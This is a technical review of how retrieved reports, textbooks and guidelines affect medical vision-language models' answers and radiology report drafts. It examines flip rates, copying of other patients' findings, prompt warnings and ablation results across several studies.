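About half of the errors were ones the model would not have made without retrieval. This ratio doesn't show whether retrieval did more harm than good, because it leaves out the answers that retrieval corrected.

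We can judge the size of these ratios by comparing them with the model's accuracy without retrieval. If the answers with retrieval had no connection with the answers without it, the final errors would be an ordinary sample of all the questions, and the share that the model had first got right would equal that accuracy. For LLaVA-Med-1.5, the accuracy was 75.47%, 63.03% and 75.79% on the three collections. The measured ratios are all lower, but not by much. Assuming that both sets of figures come from the same questions, the model's own reading still had some influence on its final answers. In the invented test the gap is far wider, with a ratio of 27% against an accuracy without retrieval of 70%.

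In a follow-up paper, *MMed-RAG*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran two tests on the same model with the Harvard-FairVLMed eye images. GPT-4 had written the yes-or-no questions from the patients' reports. In one test, when the model also received retrieved reports, it gave wrong answers to 43.31% of the questions it had first answered correctly.

For the other test, Xia and colleagues replaced each image with a very noisy, unrelated one that had a different correct answer. They took the questions that the model now got wrong, still counting the original image's answer as correct, and added reports retrieved for the original image. The model then got 55.08% of these questions right. It couldn't have found those answers in the new image, which didn't show the patient. They call this percentage the copy-reference rate, and it corresponds closely to Chen and colleagues' modality disalignment.

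That doesn't quite prove that the model copied the answers from the reports. On a yes-or-no question, a wrong answer that changes for any reason becomes right, so some of the 55.08% might have changed because the prompt got longer. Adding mismatched reports to the same noisy images would test this. If 20% of the answers became "right" with those too, only about 35 percentage points could be due to what the original reports said.

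The 43.31% has a different problem, which is that *MMed-RAG* describes it in two ways. The method section gives it as a share of the answers first correct. The results section calls it the "proportion of errors affected by RAG interference", which would make it a share of the final errors, as in *RULE*. (It is the starting point for measuring how far training reduces over-reliance, so the choice matters there too.)

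The two versions imply different amounts of harm. LLaVA-Med-1.5 got 63.03% of the eye questions right without retrieval. If 43.31% is a share of those correct answers, retrieval turned about 27 correct answers wrong per 100 questions. If it is a share of the final errors, and accuracy stayed at 63%, the number is about 16.

Judging by the arithmetic, the figure is probably the share of final errors. If retrieval had spoiled 27 answers while accuracy stayed level, it would also have had to correct 27 of the 37 first errors. The model with retrieval would have been right on 74% of the questions it had first got wrong but only 57% of those it had first got right, which would be very odd. A fall in accuracy seems unlikely, since adding retrieval alone raised the model's average question-answering score on these images from 66.63 to 72.69. However, the method section explicitly describes the figure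 differently, so it shouldn't be compared with figures from other studies until the discrepancy is cleared up.

### The same check on newer models

The negative flip rates that Restrepo and colleagues report for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models also need careful interpretation. The researchers describe the rate as the share of correct answers that turned into errors. In one test, which paired each chest X-ray with clinical text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.17, and its negative flip rate was 0.660.

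If the model had lost 66% of its correct answers, its accuracy would still have been at least 0.28. The rate must therefore be a share of all questions, as in the original formula, and the share of correct answers lost is closer to 80%. GPT-5's figures don't fit either formula exactly. Its accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.18, so at least 65% of all its answers must have changed from right to wrong, but its rate was 0.619.

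A flip rate is also hard to interpret without a description of the added text. When Restrepo and colleagues added irrelevant earlier reports instead of contradictory ones, the rate was at most 0.012 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.028 for GPT-5, while LLaVA-1.5, a much older model, reached 0.181. The two newer models were, however, very bad at resisting text that gave the opposite diagnosis.

### Answers that would have changed anyway

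Some answers change between runs for reasons unrelated to the retrieved text. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce "Yes" in one run and "No" in the next.

Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, measured how much this matters for text questions. They asked a DeepSeek model 400 general-knowledge questions, each twice with a small document collection and twice with a much larger one. Answers from different collections disagreed in meaning 21.1% of the time, but two answers from the same collection disagreed 10.9% of the time, so about half of the apparent effect was ordinary variation. Accuracy changed by only 1.5 points. On 40 of the questions, the model gave the same answer twice with the small collection and a different answer twice with the large one, which is much better evidence that the documents changed the answer.

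The remedy is to run each condition twice. If a second run without retrieval in the invented test gets 25 of the 700 originally correct answers wrong, retrieval probably accounts for only about 35 of the 60 losses.

A builder can also set the model to always choose the most probable word, which removes most of the randomness but not the effect of the prompt's layout. Restrepo and colleagues used this setting and asked the same questions with four prompts that differed only in wording and structure. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.753 for GPT-5 but only 0.391 for LLaVA-1.5. Retrieval adds headings and instructions to the prompt, and these could change a few answers whatever the reports contain. Running the model once more with neutral text of the same length under the same headings would show how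 many.

Lucky guesses can also inflate the switch-to-wrong rate, because a model is unlikely to repeat them. With Lee and colleagues' 12 labels, random guessing gets 8.3% right. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision scored exactly 8.3% from the images alone, or 20 cases out of 240. Its switch-to-wrong rate is therefore calculated from 20 answers that may all have been lucky, and most of them would probably have changed whatever text the model received. GPT-5.5 scored 30.4%, so its rate is more reliable, being calculated from 73 cases.

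Even reliable context can make a model get cases wrong that it would otherwise get right. Claude Opus 4.7 got 51 of the 240 cases right from the current X-ray alone, but only 34 when it also received an earlier X-ray of the same patient. So it missed at least 17 of those 51 cases when given both X-rays. Some of these misses may be due to the model's answers varying from run to run, and repeating the test would help show how many.

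The size of the test limits what any of these comparisons can establish. Irankhah and Arif give a 95% interval for the net gain, the number of answers gained (G) minus the number lost (L):

(G − L) ± 1.96 √( n [ g + l − (g − l)² ] )

Here n is the number of questions, and g and l are G and L divided by n. For the invented test, the net gain is 80 ± 27, so retrieval clearly helps overall. The McNemar test, a standard test for paired results, gives the same result using only the 200 answers that changed between right and wrong. If retrieval made no difference to accuracy, these should split roughly 100 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a split of 140 to 60 is far outside the expected range.

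The harm is harder to estimate precisely than the gain. For 60 losses among 700 correct answers, the 95% interval runs from 6.7% to 10.9%. With 100 questions and the same proportions, 6 losses among 70 correct answers would give an interval from 4% to 17%. The net gain would be 8 ± 9 percentage points, so the builder couldn't be sure that retrieval helped. These intervals also treat every question as independent. If the test asks ten questions about each X-ray, one misleading report can spoil several answers, so the builder should calculate the uncertainty by patient instead of by question.

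## When another patient's report is taken as the diagnosis

A one-word answer doesn't show where it came from. If a model changes a correct "No" to "Yes" when reports are added to its input, it may have copied a report, or the longer prompt may have changed a close decision. Copying is easier to identify in a written report. If a draft describes a tube that the patient doesn't have, in the same words as another patient's report, the description almost certainly came from that report.

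Idoko and colleagues looked for this kind of evidence by having LLaVA-1.5 write three reports for each of 100 MIMIC-CXR studies: one from the X-ray alone, one with three reports that BiomedCLIP retrieved from a pool of 400 studies, and one with three mismatched reports.

### Higher scores and more false findings

| | X-ray alone | Retrieved reports | Mismatched reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical F1 | 0.201 | 0.402 | 0.043 |
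| Outputs with any false finding | 32% | 80% | 98% |
| Outputs with a retrieval-induced hallucination | 0% | 76% | 98% |
| Outputs sharing any finding with the retrieved reports | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Clinical F1 compares CheXbert's labels for the model's output with its labels for the radiologist's report. Ordinary retrieval doubled this score, but four in five outputs now contained a false finding. The score and the false findings both rose because the model added many findings, some of them true. In 55 of the 100 studies, it reported a true finding that it had missed from the X-ray alone.

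The 0% for retrieval-induced hallucination without retrieval is true by definition, since there were no retrieved reports to match. A fairer starting point is the 32% of outputs that already had some false finding. Of the other 68, all but one gained a false finding when the model received mismatched reports. (The 98% in the last column is slightly puzzling, because five of the normal X-rays were paired with "mismatched" reports that also had no labelled abnormality. Copied mentions of medical devices may make up the difference.)

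In one study, the radiologist's report listed no abnormality, and LLaVA-1.5 also found none when given only the X-ray. When it was also given retrieved reports, it reported a lung lesion that appeared only in those reports. It reported six false findings when the reports were mismatched.

How much did the X-ray contribute to the F1 of 0.402? A rough estimate is possible from the search results. On average, 27.2% of the abnormalities in the retrieved reports were also in the patient's true report, and the retrieved reports covered 60.4% of the true abnormalities in patients who had any. Treating these as precision and recall gives

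F1 = 2 × 0.272 × 0.604 / (0.272 + 0.604) = 0.375

So a program that listed every abnormality in the three reports, without using the X-ray, might have scored nearly as well as LLaVA-1.5. This estimate is approximate because it combines averages over different sets of studies, but it suggests that a doubled F1 is weak evidence of better image reading.

Counts like these also depend on consistent labelling. Idoko and colleagues earlier used a labelling tool that had one vocabulary for the outputs and another for the radiologists' reports. It could not match "pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lungs) in an output with the label "Edema" in the true report, so it counted every such mention as a hallucination. Labelling both with CheXbert removed this error.

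### Chance overlap and copied sentences

Three full reports mention many findings, so a finding that the model made up by itself could easily appear in one of them by chance. To measure how often this happens, Idoko and colleagues compared the outputs written from the X-ray alone with the reports that the model would have received in the other conditions. In 18% of studies, the output contained a false finding that was also in those unseen reports. The observed rates of 76% and 98% are four to five times this chance rate.

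The comparison probably overstates the gap, because the model also invented fewer findings without retrieval. In that condition, only 32 outputs contained a false finding, and 18 of those (56%) matched the unseen reports. If retrieval had only made the model list more findings, without copying any, about 45 of the 80 outputs with false findings would have matched by chance, and somewhat more if each output contained several. The observed number was 76, which is still well above that.

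The wording of the outputs is better evidence. Idoko and colleagues searched each output for a run of eight words that also appeared in a retrieved report but not in the patient's true report. They found one in 95% of outputs with ordinary retrieval, in all outputs with mismatched reports, and in none of those written from the X-ray alone. With ordinary retrieval, the longest copied run in an output was typically 17 words, and the maximum was 70.

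Some of these eight-word runs could be stock phrases. Radiologists in one hospital often reuse the same sentences about a normal heart or clear lungs, and a general-purpose model working from the image alone is unlikely to produce them by chance. It would help to know how often a radiologist's own report shares eight words with the retrieved ones. But the published examples are clearly about particular people, and they describe a device, an earlier scan and surgery that belonged to other patients. One output includes "right sided PICC line tip is in the cavoatrial junction", which describes a thin tube running from an arm vein to the entrance of the heart. Another includes a goitre "as seen on prior CT", and a third includes "right breast is absent".

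CheXbert has no label for a goitre or a missing breast, so the hallucination rate can leave out such errors. A doctor who knows the patient would immediately notice that a report of a missing breast was false. A lung lesion copied from another patient's report is more dangerous, because a chest X-ray might really show one.

The eight-word search needs no labels or radiologist, so a developer can run it on every draft. It won't catch a copied diagnosis if the model has reworded it.

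### Why healthy patients get abnormal reports

For 24 of the 28 X-rays without a labelled abnormality, the system retrieved at least one abnormal report. Idoko and colleagues attribute this to BiomedCLIP's embeddings, which they think mainly reflect the patient's build and how the X-ray was taken. X-rays of two people with similar builds, taken from the same angle on the same kind of machine, can have nearly identical embeddings even if one person has a small effusion.

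The similarity scores fit this explanation. The best match for every X-ray scored between 0.860 and 0.979, so almost everything in the pool looked alike. Studies with a retrieval-induced hallucination had an average best score of 0.944, compared with 0.941 for the rest. When Idoko and colleagues divided the studies into four groups by similarity, the hallucination rates from lowest to highest similarity were 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%. A high score therefore did not mean the reports were safe to use. The team's simulations suggest that comparing the findings themselves would work better.

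The figure of 24 out of 28 is weaker evidence for the explanation than it seems, because it also depends on the share of normal studies in the pool. If normal studies were as scarce there as in the test set, a search that ignored disease would almost never return three normal reports. BiomedCLIP returned three normal reports for four of the 28 normal X-rays, so it must have picked up some information about disease. A shortage of normal reports could explain much of the remaining failure, and repeating the search with more normal studies in the pool would show how much.

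Even a well-matched report can mislead, because it may also describe findings unrelated to the match. *AR-RRG* (2026), which proposes retrieval by anatomical region, notes that a whole report usually covers several regions, only some of them relevant to the new image. A report retrieved for its effusion may also mention a pacemaker and an old rib fracture.

The problem seems to lie in both the search program and the model that writes the report, although Idoko and colleagues conclude that it lies only in the search program. LLaVA-1.5 copied from nearly everything it was given, whereas a radiologist given three abnormal reports with a normal X-ray would not copy them.

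Jung and Wang (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, studied the answering model instead. They supplied accurate text, so a bad search could not have caused the errors. Two medical models, MedGemma-4B and the chest X-ray model CheXagent-8B, still got some questions wrong that they had answered correctly from the image alone. Their outputs shared far more wording with the end of the supplied text than with its beginning or middle. When only one of five segments contained the correct information, accuracy was highest if that segment came last. Developers can check for the same order effect by reordering the retrieved reports and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

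Jung and Wang also measured attention, the set of weights that a model gives to the pieces of its input when it produces a word. The weights add up to 1. If Aᵢ is the weight on image piece i, the total attention to the image is

M = Σᵢ Aᵢ

and the sharpness of that attention is

S = 1 − (−Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ) / log n

where aᵢ = Aᵢ / M and n is the number of image pieces. Sharpness is 0 when the model spreads its attention evenly over the image and 1 when all of it falls on one piece. With four pieces that receive 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the image's share, S is about 0.32.

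Both measures fell when the researchers added text. Some fall in M is unavoidable, since the same total attention is spread over a longer input, but that doesn't explain why the remaining attention to the image became more diffuse. In one general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two measures were about the same whether the answer with retrieval was right or wrong. Jung and Wang take this as a sign that many of the right answers were copied from retrieved text that happened to be right. It could also mean that the measures don't capture what determines the answer.

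### Newer and medically trained models

The 100 test studies came from only 27 patients, so the results are not independent. Even if we cautiously count them as 27 results, the 95% interval for the rate of retrieval-induced hallucination runs from about 57% to 88%, so the small sample is no reason to doubt that the effect exists in this system. Its size in another system is much less certain. A pool of 400 studies offers few good matches, and BiomedCLIP is weaker at radiology search than the model Chen and colleagues trained. LLaVA-1.5 is also an old, general-purpose model that missed most findings when it had only the X-ray, so its own reading of the image could do little to counter the retrieved text.

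No one seems to have repeated this three-way test yet on a newer model trained to write radiology reports. The closest results come from question answering. *Reducing Hallucinations of Medical Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested RadFM, a medical model trained to handle several images at once, on 9,411 yes-or-no questions about diseases in MIMIC-CXR images. In one condition, RadFM also received five reports on similar images from other patients.

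Without reports, RadFM had a recall of 0.206 and a precision of 0.921, so its positive diagnoses were rare but usually correct. With reports, recall rose to 0.943 and precision fell to 0.760. For every 100 diseases actually present, correct diagnoses rose from about 21 to 94, and false positives rose from about 2 to 30. These counts are approximate because the published F1 scores don't follow from the precision and recall, which suggests that some of the figures were averaged differently.

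RadFM behaved much like LLaVA-1.5, with many more true findings and many more false ones. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because F1 also rose when there was no text to copy. It went from 0.381 to 0.705 when Chu and colleagues supplied only the other patients' X-rays, and to 0.711 when they supplied only the reports. Perhaps almost any extra material made RadFM more likely to answer "Yes". A run with neutral text would help to check this.

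Supplying both the X-rays and the reports gave an F1 of 0.721. Chu and colleagues had argued that using text alone means treating another patient's image as interchangeable with the current one, and that a model should be able to compare the two. The comparison helped RadFM a little, but Chen and colleagues found that adding the retrieved images made their own system slightly worse.

Chen and colleagues' system has a stronger search program and a medical model, but the answering model still seems to cause most of its errors. They used another model, Lingshu-32B, to classify the 235 radiology questions that the system got wrong. It attributed 46 to missing evidence and 178 to the answering model, which either hadn't combined the text with the image or had been misled. That second category includes both ignoring good text and following bad text, which need opposite remedies.

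Lee and colleagues and Restrepo and colleagues both found that, in the newest general-purpose models, misleading text overrode correct readings of the image when it was presented as part of the patient's own record. Those results don't show how often the same models would copy a report clearly marked as another patient's.

Common scoring methods can also hide copying. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *TEMMED-BENCH*, tried handing in the closest retrieved report, unchanged, as the finished report. They scored it by averaging three measures of how much wording it shared with the radiologist's report:

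| Test collection | MMed-RAG with retrieval | Closest report, unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| IU-Xray | 29.80 | 30.03 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 18.69 | 23.81 |

A complete copy of another patient's report scored higher on both collections than MMed-RAG, the trained system that followed *RULE*. Choosing between systems by shared wording may therefore favor the one that copies the most. Builders should always include the unchanged closest report in the comparison and discard any metric on which it scores highest.

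### Warnings in the prompt

A builder can try to prevent copying by telling the model what the retrieved reports are. The prompts in four of these papers explain this to very different degrees.

| Prompt | How it describes the report | What the answer should be based on | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues, *RULE* | A "reference report" | The image and the report | None |
| Chu and colleagues | A report on a similar image | The patient's image and the reference images and reports | None |
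| Chen and colleagues | One of the "Reference Reports" | The "Retrieved Contents", which are the documents | Not a direct basis for diagnosis |
| Zhang and colleagues | An example, with the new X-rays coming from "another patient" | The two new X-rays | Not for direct use in diagnosis |

The prompt in *RULE* encourages this error because it gives the report the same weight as the image. A model that answers "Yes" because the reference report mentions an effusion has followed its instructions. The prompt may have contributed to the high over-reliance in that paper, although nobody seems to have rerun the test with a different one.

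Chen and colleagues' prompt contains the warning about reference reports, but it also instructs the model to answer "based on the Retrieved Contents", a heading that covers textbook passages and other documents. The image comes first in the prompt, but no sentence tells the model to base its answer on it. Zhang and colleagues' wording is the clearest of the four because it separates the two patients and names the new X-rays as the basis for the answer.

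It is unclear whether a warning works, because no published study seems to have compared the same system with and without one, using other patients' reports. Zhang and colleagues included the warning in all their tests. Adding a retrieved report raised question-answering accuracy for 11 of 12 models and lowered it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 69.90% to 66.25%. The gains might have been larger or smaller without the warning.

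An example that Chen and colleagues present as a success suggests that a warning doesn't stop a model from copying. The model had to write a report on a chest X-ray, and one of the reference reports described low lung volumes with probable partial collapse at both lung bases, followed by "No evidence of congestive heart failure". The model's report repeated both statements word for word. The excerpt they print from the radiologist's report includes the lung finding but not the sentence about heart failure. That sentence may well be true of this patient, but it appeared in another patient's report, and nothing in the output shows that the model checked it against the image.

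The reports influenced Chen and colleagues' model even though it was instructed not to base a diagnosis on them directly. Without them, its accuracy fell from 80.42% to 75.08% on the radiology questions and from 86.00% to 81.33% on the eye questions.

Experiments on related instructions have found small effects. *Words or Vision* (2025) paired questions about everyday photographs with text that contradicted the image. The contradictory text cut LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy from 79.45% to 28.69%, and an instruction to focus on the image raised it to only 34.27%. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 85.51% to 50.79%, and the instruction raised it to 54.78%. In both models, the instruction recovered about a ninth of the loss. It also slightly lowered accuracy when the added text was irrelevant.

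These are older models, and newer ones may follow instructions better. In its chest X-ray tests, *ModaLens* (2026) warns MedGemma-27B that the report may be wrong, but the report is the patient's own. A model might be more likely to ignore a report that is clearly about another patient, and this still needs testing.

A builder can test the warning by running the same questions with ordinary and mismatched retrieval, each with and without the warning. A useful warning should reduce the errors copied from mismatched reports while keeping most of the corrections that suitable reports provide. If it removes both, the model is ignoring the reports, and leaving them out would take less computation.

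Samanta's system uses the X-ray only to search for reports, then writes the draft entirely from short extracts of them. No warning can help the model that writes the draft, because it never receives the image. One published draft includes the sentence "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality", citing two other patients' reports. The citations accurately show where the words came from, but those reports cannot establish that this patient has no acute problem. Radiologists did not formally review the drafts in Samanta's evaluation. They might have caught such errors, or the citations might have reassured them.

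### When copying hides a disease

Most of this evidence concerns models reporting diseases that the patient doesn't have. Idoko and colleagues are particularly worried about clinics with few radiologists, where a false finding on a healthy person's X-ray can lead to needless scans and referrals. But a normal report can also make a model leave out a disease that is visible in the image.

The question from Chen and colleagues about an X-ray with a mass shows how this could happen. One of the retrieved reports described scarring in both lungs. Another, about a patient who had just had surgery, said there were no abnormalities. A model that copied the second report would have answered "No" and missed the mass.

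Idoko and colleagues' definition of retrieval-induced hallucination would not cover this error, because the output contains no false finding. A builder therefore also needs to count the true findings that the model reports from the image alone but omits when it receives normal reports.

In Chen and colleagues' example, the untrained Lingshu-7B answered "No" and their finished system answered "Yes". They don't state whether Lingshu-7B had received the reports, so it may simply have failed to detect the mass. They credit the finished system with rejecting the misleading report in favour of clear visual evidence. That may be right, but the search had also returned a passage explaining that a chest X-ray can reveal a mass in the middle of the chest, and the "Yes" could have been based on that passage.

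## What textbooks and guidelines change in the answer

A textbook passage can supply a rule that links a sign to a diagnosis, but the model has to apply that rule to what it finds in the image. If it misreads the image, even a sound rule will lead it to a wrong answer.

### A tumour that contains fat

Chen and colleagues give an example from MRI, which can produce several kinds of image of the same body part, with different tissues bright in each. On a T1-weighted image, fat is bright and fluid is dark. On a T2-weighted image, fluid is bright and fat is usually fairly bright too. An additional setting, fat suppression, darkens fat and leaves most other tissue much the same.

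The question was "What is the observation in this image?", and the gold answer was "Fat-containing tumor". The untrained Lingshu-7B answered "Calcified mass". HeteroRAG's search returned a report on damaged ankle bones, which was no help, and a passage about tissue that has a high signal on T1 "similar to subcutaneous fat", a medium to high signal on T2, and a low signal with fat suppression. HeteroRAG gave the correct answer. The passage makes this reasoning possible:

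1. On a T1-weighted image, the lump is as bright as the fat under the skin.
2. Tissue that is this bright on T1, and goes dark with fat suppression, is fat.
3. The lump therefore contains fat.

Only the second step comes from the passage. The first has to come from the image.

Chen and colleagues conclude that HeteroRAG used the passage to recognise the signs of fat. That is plausible, but the example doesn't establish it. The question came with a single image, so the model couldn't compare a plain image with a fat-suppressed one, as the full rule requires. The model may also have recognised the fat before it had the passage. HeteroRAG generates its search queries after processing the image, and a search is unlikely to return a passage on fat signal unless the query mentioned fat or something similar. Asking the question again without the passage would show whether the answer depended on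 it.

The same passage can mislead a model that mistakes a T2-weighted image for a T1-weighted one. Suppose the image shows a cyst, a sac of fluid that appears bright on T2-weighted images. The model will find a bright lump, apply the rule and answer "Fat-containing tumor". The answer is wrong even though everything in the passage is true, and a checker comparing the two would find good support for the answer.

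The model can also read the image correctly but apply only part of the rule for identifying fat. Both fat and blood that leaked into tissue a few days ago can be bright on T1, so a model that checks only T1 brightness will call both fat. Fat suppression distinguishes them because it darkens fat but leaves blood bright.

Better documents can't fix the first kind of mistake. If a model reads the signal correctly in 70% of such images, it can make a sound argument for at most 70% of them, even with a perfect passage every time.

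Another of Chen and colleagues' examples shows that a document may contribute little to a correct answer. The question was about the growth pattern of a lesion in a tissue image, and the gold answer was "Lobular". Chen and colleagues count one retrieved passage that mentioned "infiltrating lobular carcinoma" as further support. But this cancer is named after the lobules of the breast, and its cells typically spread in single file, so the passage contains the word "lobular" without giving any reason to apply it to this lesion.

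### Removing one source at a time

Chen and colleagues removed the sources from HeteroRAG in turn to estimate what each contributes. They used three test sets that had no training questions of their own, so the model couldn't have learned patterns specific to those sets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Radiology (1,200 questions) | Eye (1,200) | Pathology (343) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B, unchanged | 74.92 | 80.83 | 49.27 |
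| Lingshu-7B, fine-tuned without retrieved text | 75.00 | 82.17 | 63.85 |
| HeteroRAG, all sources | 80.42 | 86.00 | 72.89 |
| No reference reports | 75.08 | 81.33 | 62.97 |
| No documents | 74.17 | 79.08 | 53.94 |
| No research articles | 79.42 | 84.33 | 68.80 |
| No Wikipedia | 77.75 | 84.00 | 67.64 |
| No textbooks | 75.17 | 80.92 | 67.06 |
| No guidelines | 79.33 | 84.58 | 69.68 |
| No knowledge graph | 78.58 | 83.25 | 66.47 |
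| No retrieval at all | 74.33 | 80.58 | 49.85 |

On all three sets, removing the documents hurt performance more than removing the reference reports. Among the documents, textbooks mattered most for radiology and eye images, and the knowledge graph mattered most for pathology. Removing the guidelines reduced the number of correct answers by only 13 for radiology and 17 for eye images. This may be because guidelines mostly give advice on tests and treatment, while the radiology and eye sets come from collections built for image classification, so their questions are mostly about what an image shows. Guidelines could still be useful for deciding whether a patient needs another scan.

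These losses probably overstate how much the documents help, because every prompt Chen and colleagues used in preference tuning contained the full set of retrieved text. They then appear to have removed the sources without retraining the model.

With no retrieval, the model got 74.33% of the radiology questions right. Adding only reports lowered this to 74.17%, and adding only documents raised it to 75.08%, but adding both raised it to 80.42%. The model probably does badly whenever part of its usual prompt is missing, though it may instead be that the two kinds of text complement each other remarkably well.

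The individual collections show the same thing. If textbooks and encyclopedias overlapped, so that one could stand in for the other, removing them one at a time would cost less in total than removing them all together. In radiology the five separate losses add up to 11.9 points, but removing all the documents cost only 6.3. Some of each loss is therefore probably due to disrupting the prompt. (If Chen and colleagues kept the prompt's instruction to rely on the "Retrieved Contents" when they removed the documents, it referred the model to an empty heading.)

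It would be fairer to train a separate model for each combination of sources. Chen and colleagues came closest to this by training K-LLaVA, another team's method, to use documents alone. It scored 76.00% on radiology and 83.75% on eye images, which is 1.0 and 1.6 points higher than fine-tuning without retrieved text, but 61.81% on pathology, which is 2.0 points lower. This comparison may undervalue documents, because K-LLaVA searched for them by image and question embeddings, which worked less well than written queries in HeteroRAG.

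### How much was fine-tuning?

Pathology had the largest gain from fine-tuning and retrieval together, with accuracy rising from 49.27% to 72.89%, or 81 more correct answers out of 343. Fine-tuning alone raised accuracy to 63.85%, which accounts for 50 of the 81. Those 50 don't depend on retrieved text, and the model may have learned only how to answer in the expected form from the training questions.

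Lingshu-7B also had an unusually low starting point. DoLa, which changes how the model chooses each word and needs no training or retrieval, raised its pathology score to 66.76%. Two other medical models, LLaVA-Med-7B and HuatuoGPT-V-7B, both scored 66.18% without retrieval. When Chen and colleagues applied the full HeteroRAG method, including training, these two models gained 2.9 and 4.4 points respectively, compared with 23.6 for Lingshu-7B.

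The estimated benefit of retrieval therefore depends heavily on the comparison. Chen and colleagues turned off retrieval in the finished model, saw its pathology score fall to 49.85%, and took this as proof that the gain was due to retrieved knowledge. That is a drop of 23 points, but the gain over the fine-tuned model is 9. On radiology the two comparisons give 6.1 and 5.4 points, and on eye images 5.4 and 3.8, so a benefit remains on all three sets. It comes from reports and documents together, and the experiments don't reliably show how much each contributes.

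A larger model can partly make up for the lack of retrieved documents. Lingshu-32B, with no retrieval, scored 80.58% on the radiology questions, slightly above HeteroRAG's 80.42%, but it was 1.75 points behind on eye images.

### Other tests with images

Retrieved facts can also lower scores on image questions. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *MKG-RAG-Bench*, searched a medical knowledge graph built from hospital data to answer questions from two standard radiology sets, VQA-RAD and SLAKE. In every setting they tried, models scored lower with retrieval than without it. They suggest that the graph lacked the facts the questions needed and that the search filled the prompt with irrelevant ones. The scores measured only how much wording the models' answers shared with the reference answers.

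Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Reasoning-with-Retrieval Framework for Medical Multimodal Large Language Models*, had more success by training a model to search while it reasons. They rewarded it for queries that fitted the image as well as the question, and for retrieved text that made it more confident of the correct answer. On 824 questions about heart ultrasound, the untrained model scored 40.4%. Training that rewarded only correct answers and the right output format raised this to 45.3%, and adding the search rewards raised it to 51.1%, so better searching probably accounts for about half of the gain. Instead of textbooks, their library contained medical knowledge that GPT-4o had written from the captions of published images.

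Guidelines may also help a model find the right part of an image. In *RAD* (2025), adding guideline text to a diagnosis model made the areas it highlighted on chest X-rays match boxes drawn by clinicians more closely. This is encouraging because a document can't locate a sign in an image by itself. But a model can highlight the right area and still give the wrong diagnosis.

### What text-only studies add

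The most careful studies of retrieved medical documents use no images. Their questions describe the findings in words, so the model doesn't have to detect them. A text version of the tumour question would state that the lump is bright on T1 and dark with fat suppression. If documents don't help the model answer such questions, the cause can't be that it misread an image.

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* is such a text-only study. Its expert evaluation covered 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of medical licensing exams. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each one with and without retrieval. Eighteen medical students and doctors checked the retrieved passages and the answers against a list of facts that an adequate answer needed. The search used MedCPT, as HeteroRAG does for documents, and a similar mix of articles, textbooks, Wikipedia and guidelines,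 but it used the original question as the query.

Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages contained any of the needed facts, and for 31% of the questions none of the 16 did. Retrieval lowered the share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual error from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 39.5% to 38.5%. It also made both models' answers less complete. The size of the harm is uncertain because GPT-4o's drop is a net 12 of 200 answers, and the experts agreed only moderately about what was factual.

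When the search failed to find a needed fact, Llama-3.1-8B was less likely to include it than when it answered without retrieval. Its completeness score for such facts was 46.7% without retrieval and 39.4% with it. The model could supply some of these facts on its own but left them out when given other text. For an image question, the equivalent would be a model that can recognise a fatty tumour but doesn't mention the possibility because the retrieved passages are about something else.

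The researchers also tested GPT-5.4, one of the two best models in the study. Ordinary retrieval lowered its accuracy by 2.6 points on five sets of medical questions and by 5.0 points on published clinical cases. Better queries and a filter for irrelevant passages recovered most of that loss, but GPT-5.4 still scored about a point lower than without retrieval.

Results were more favourable in a text-only radiology study, *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025). It describes RaR, a system that searches the online reference Radiopaedia for evidence on each possible answer and collects what it finds in a short report. Across 25 models and 104 questions, mean accuracy was 75% with RaR, 69% with a single search and 67% without retrieval.

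A radiologist judged the retrieved text relevant for 48 of the 104 questions (46%), with a single incorrect or off-topic statement enough to disqualify it. Accuracy rose from 68% to 81% on those 48 questions, but only from about 66% to 70% on the other 56, as calculated from the published averages. Around three quarters of the total gain therefore came from the questions with relevant evidence, as expected if the text itself was helping.

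The radiologist also improved, from 51% of the questions correct unaided to 68% with the same retrieved text. GPT-4o-mini had already organised the evidence from Radiopaedia for and against each option before the models received it, so a small model was also getting help from a stronger one. That may partly explain why Ministral-8B rose from 47% to 66%, while the six largest models showed no significant gain as a group. Among those six, o3 rose from 86% to 88% and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 82% to 80%. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 76% to 86%, but 104 questions are too few to be sure of a change of that size in one model.

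### How documents cause errors

The simplest error is to use an irrelevant passage. In the expert evaluation, one question was whether poison ivy is contagious. The search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B included some of that material in its answer. Passages on the right subject are harder to reject. GPT-4o gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used that dose but hadn't examined its safety.

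In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) compared passages on the right subject with the correct evidence. Models had to decide whether a health claim was supported, contradicted or not addressed. Their average F1 was 0.331 with the claim alone, 0.343 with retrieved research abstracts and 0.648 with the correct evidence. The models could use good evidence, but the search rarely supplied it. This test was also text-only.

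Across all three test sets of image questions, Lingshu-32B labeled 126 of HeteroRAG's 496 wrong answers (25%) as cases where the retrieved text lacked the necessary facts. The share was highest for pathology, at 44%. These labels don't show whether the retrieved text caused the error or only failed to prevent it.

**Outdated or conflicting guidance** can mislead a model even when the retrieved passage is exactly on the subject. The Fleischner Society, a group of chest specialists, recommended another CT scan after a year for a solid 5 mm lung nodule in a low-risk patient in its 2005 guideline, but no routine follow-up in its 2017 revision. A model could measure the nodule correctly, retrieve the 2005 version and recommend an unnecessary scan, and looking at the image again wouldn't reveal the mistake.

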